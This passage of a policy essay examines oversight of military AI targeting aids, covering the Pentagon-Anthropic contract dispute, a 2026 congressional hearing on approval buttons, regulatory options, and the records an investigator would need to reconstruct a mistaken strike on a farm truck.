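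The declaration also calls for methods, data sources and documentation that defence personnel can audit. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI contain a similar requirement. Both requirements concern how engineers built the software, so an auditor could find complete and accurate records of the training images and still be unable to learn what the operator saw during a strike.

US policy has since put more weight on speed. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its aims. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military workflows around what AI can now do. It also directs officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which led to the dispute with Anthropic.

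Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon replied that it planned neither use, but that a supplier could not set limits on lawful military operations. In late February 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation made under another law. Both rulings were provisional and left open whether the government may shut out a supplier for keeping such limits. Later developments in the two cases are less clear.

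The dispute had little to do with display-only systems. Anthropic already supplied Claude for use in Maven, and its exception for fully autonomous weapons did not prevent staff from using AI to help find, describe or rank targets for people to approve. Even if the company had won every point, software could still have marked the farm truck and a language model could still have written the summary the commander read.

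### An approval button is not proof of control

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. According to Military Times, several witnesses were concerned with software that leaves the last decision to a person. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a mistake quickly enough.

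The commission opened with an example from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A detector that marked them as armed would have been right, and an officer who saw only the mark would have had a strong reason to shoot. The example shows that a person can add something to an accurate label if he has a way to get more information. It doesn't show that people are generally better judges, since the commission could choose a case in which someone judged well.

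Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cautioned against treating AI as the source of every problem. AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, the kind of help the planners of the Minab strike needed. He said that if commanders decide in advance to accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within limits that people set.

### Whether to regulate decision support

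Including decision support in a treaty on autonomous weapons would stop a government from taking a restricted weapon, adding a person who approves every target in a few seconds, and continuing almost as before. Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons may also run the same detector. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who writes on military ethics, told the hearing that policymakers should look beyond the degree of autonomy and ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Those questions apply equally to software that marks targets on an operator's screen and to a weapon's seeker.

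The practical objection to adding decision support to the present talks on autonomous weapons is strong. States needed more than ten years to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, and still disagree about what it covers. Decision support is harder to define, since maps, databases and weather forecasts all inform attacks, and including it would give opponents another reason to withhold consent. Some of the ICRC's proposed bans would also make no sense for it. A ban on weapons that target people can protect civilians and surrendering soldiers, but a ban on software that points out people would prevent its use in searching for survivors or warning a pilot about a crowd.

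Article 57 already required the commander to do everything feasible to verify the truck, whatever the software displayed. This gives some force to the argument that governments need no new rules for decision support because the law already binds whoever approves the strike. Russia makes this argument even for autonomous weapons. New procedures would also take time, which a unit under rocket fire may not have. But the duty to verify does not require a headquarters to measure how often a detector is wrong on that kind of road or to save the image the operator saw. Without those records, an investigator may be unable to establish whether anyone complied.

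Separate rules could deal with these omissions without forbidding any class of software. They could require a force to test a detector where it plans to use it, give operators the results, and keep enough of a record of each decision for an inquiry. The rules could apply only to programs whose output enters a target nomination as evidence of what the target is. This would exclude weather forecasting software but include the detector and the database that held the entry for the school at Minab.

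This seems the best of the three options for now, because one government can adopt it without waiting for other governments. A national rule is easy to repeal, though. An international agreement would be more durable, but after the November conference nobody can count on a binding one, even for autonomous weapons.

### Reconstructing the decision about the truck

Suppose a missile has killed the farmer and an investigator wants to know how it happened. A log entry with the words "target approved" and an officer's name would identify the approver and little else. The following records would let her reconstruct the decision:

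| Record | Question that it answers about the truck |
|---|---|
| Version of the detector and of every program between camera and screen | Was this the software that testers had examined, or had somebody retrained it the night before? |
| Threshold and ranking settings, with the name of whoever set them | Why did this truck appear on the screen, and why near the top of a list? |
| Original video, with times and camera position | Could anyone have recognised the pipe? |
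| The screen as the operator saw it | Did she see only "military truck" and 0.87? |
| The detector's full output | Had the software also given the truck 0.80 for "civilian truck"? |
| Other information, and whether she opened it | Did a map or an earlier report show a farm, and did she look? |
| Times of the cue, each zoom and the report | Did she watch for a minute, or click after four seconds? |
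| Each message on the way to the commander | Where did "0.87" turn into "military truck, two drones, 98 per cent"? |
| Who approved the attack, when and for what stated reason | What did the commander believe, and did he ask for another source? |

The original video and the picture on the operator's screen are different pieces of evidence. An analyst who enlarges the original on a good monitor may be able to see the pipe, but it would be unfair to judge the operator by the original if she had a compressed picture on a small screen. The investigator also needs the original to rerun the detector. Chapa told the hearing that small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce very different outputs. If the investigator runs the detector on a compressed copy and gets a score of 0.60, she cannot tell whether the software behaved differently that night or the copy changed the result.

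To repeat the detection, she also needs the stored network and its settings, not just a version number. If the makers have overwritten it with a newer model, the new one may correctly label the truck as civilian and give a false impression of what the old one did. A language model's output is harder to reproduce because the wording can change each time, so the log has to include the actual output and the instruction that produced it.

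For other information, the log needs one entry for what the system held and another for what each person opened. Before the strike on the school at Minab, an analyst's note about changes at the site was stored in a system that the people choosing targets were unlikely to see. If a log showed that the operator over the road had a land-use map on her screen and closed it, she would have to explain why. If the map existed only on another network, whoever had failed to connect the networks would have to explain that instead.

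Viewing time is easy to measure but can mislead, because an operator may not be paying attention to what is on the screen, and an expert may need only seconds to dismiss a bus. It is more useful when an investigator compares many decisions. In the earlier search for launchers, a careful operator approved about 140 of the 1,045 marks. If the log shows that another operator approved all 1,045 at four seconds each, she was hardly reviewing them. Investigators can see this only if the force also keeps the marks that operators rejected, which a file of completed strikes would leave out.

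Storage is not a serious obstacle. At five megabits a second, a 30-second clip takes up about 19 megabytes, so clips of all 1,045 marks would need about 20 gigabytes, less than an ordinary phone holds. To find out what the software missed, investigators would need all the video, about 54 gigabytes a day for each drone. That much can still be stored on the ground, but it may be too much to send over a weak military radio link.

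A more serious difficulty is that the log may change how people behave. An operator who expects a prosecutor to read her notes may stop recording doubts such as "looks like pipe". A commander who must give a reason for each of 300 approvals may paste the same sentence every time. If the log records every click but nobody recorded what the engineers and trainers did, the operator can also look like the main cause of an error. The table therefore includes settings and software versions, and an investigator should also have the test results and training records. A force could encourage honest notes by treating a recorded doubt as a reason to check the target, not as a mark against the person who had it.

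If the weapon were autonomous, several of the entries would be empty because nobody would have looked at the truck. The investigator would instead ask for the target profile, the area and time limits, the commander's information about traffic, and whatever the weapon's sensors recorded. A weapon without a radio link carries that recording on board and may destroy it on impact. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could examine a drone's code because one computer's memory was readable. A display-only system is much easier to document because the screen, software and operator are usually in places the force controls.

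### What the US military cannot look up

The US military has said that it could not determine whether AI played a part in certain strikes in Iraq in 2024. This puts in doubt its other statement that it had "no indication" of AI in the targeting that preceded a civilian's death that February. If staff do not record when they use a detector, the file will contain no indication of it even when they did use one. A single field in the target's record, naming the software that first marked or identified the object, would allow a clear answer.

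The Pentagon has also lost some of its capacity to investigate. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan included a centre for analysis and training, which federal law now requires the Pentagon to operate. In May 2026 the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published a review of the Pentagon's progress on the plan. Military Times reports that the review found that staff had been lost or reassigned, a platform for managing data on civilian harm was no longer funded, and a senior steering committee no longer met. Of these, the data platform matters most for comparing strikes. Without it, an analyst who suspects that a detector often confuses farm trucks with army trucks may have to search separate files, and she may not have permission to open them.

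Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful attacks on civilians. By law, the Pentagon sends Congress an annual report on civilian casualties, but the law does not specifically require the report to identify incidents in which AI played a part. Klasing proposed adding that requirement. Feldstein also wanted the Pentagon to check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets correctly. He asked to what extent it was verifying accuracy across thousands of strikes.

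Klasing's proposal would take few resources and would at least oblige officials to ask whether AI was involved. Its value would depend on the available records and on how "involvement" was defined. If nobody logged the cue, an official could truthfully report no known AI involvement. At Minab, the known error was in a database and Maven's part was to speed up the planning, so one official might count the strike as AI-assisted and another might not. Feldstein's review would measure accuracy better because it would include correct identifications as well as the mistakes that killed civilians.

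Congress has had trouble getting basic answers. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether staff had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and the findings that could answer that question remain unpublished. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the hearing that much of what the public knows about military AI has come from reporters and whistleblowers, not governments. Better logs alone would not change that, because the force that keeps them also decides who may read them. The farmer's family would need an investigator with legal access to the files and permission to publish her findings.
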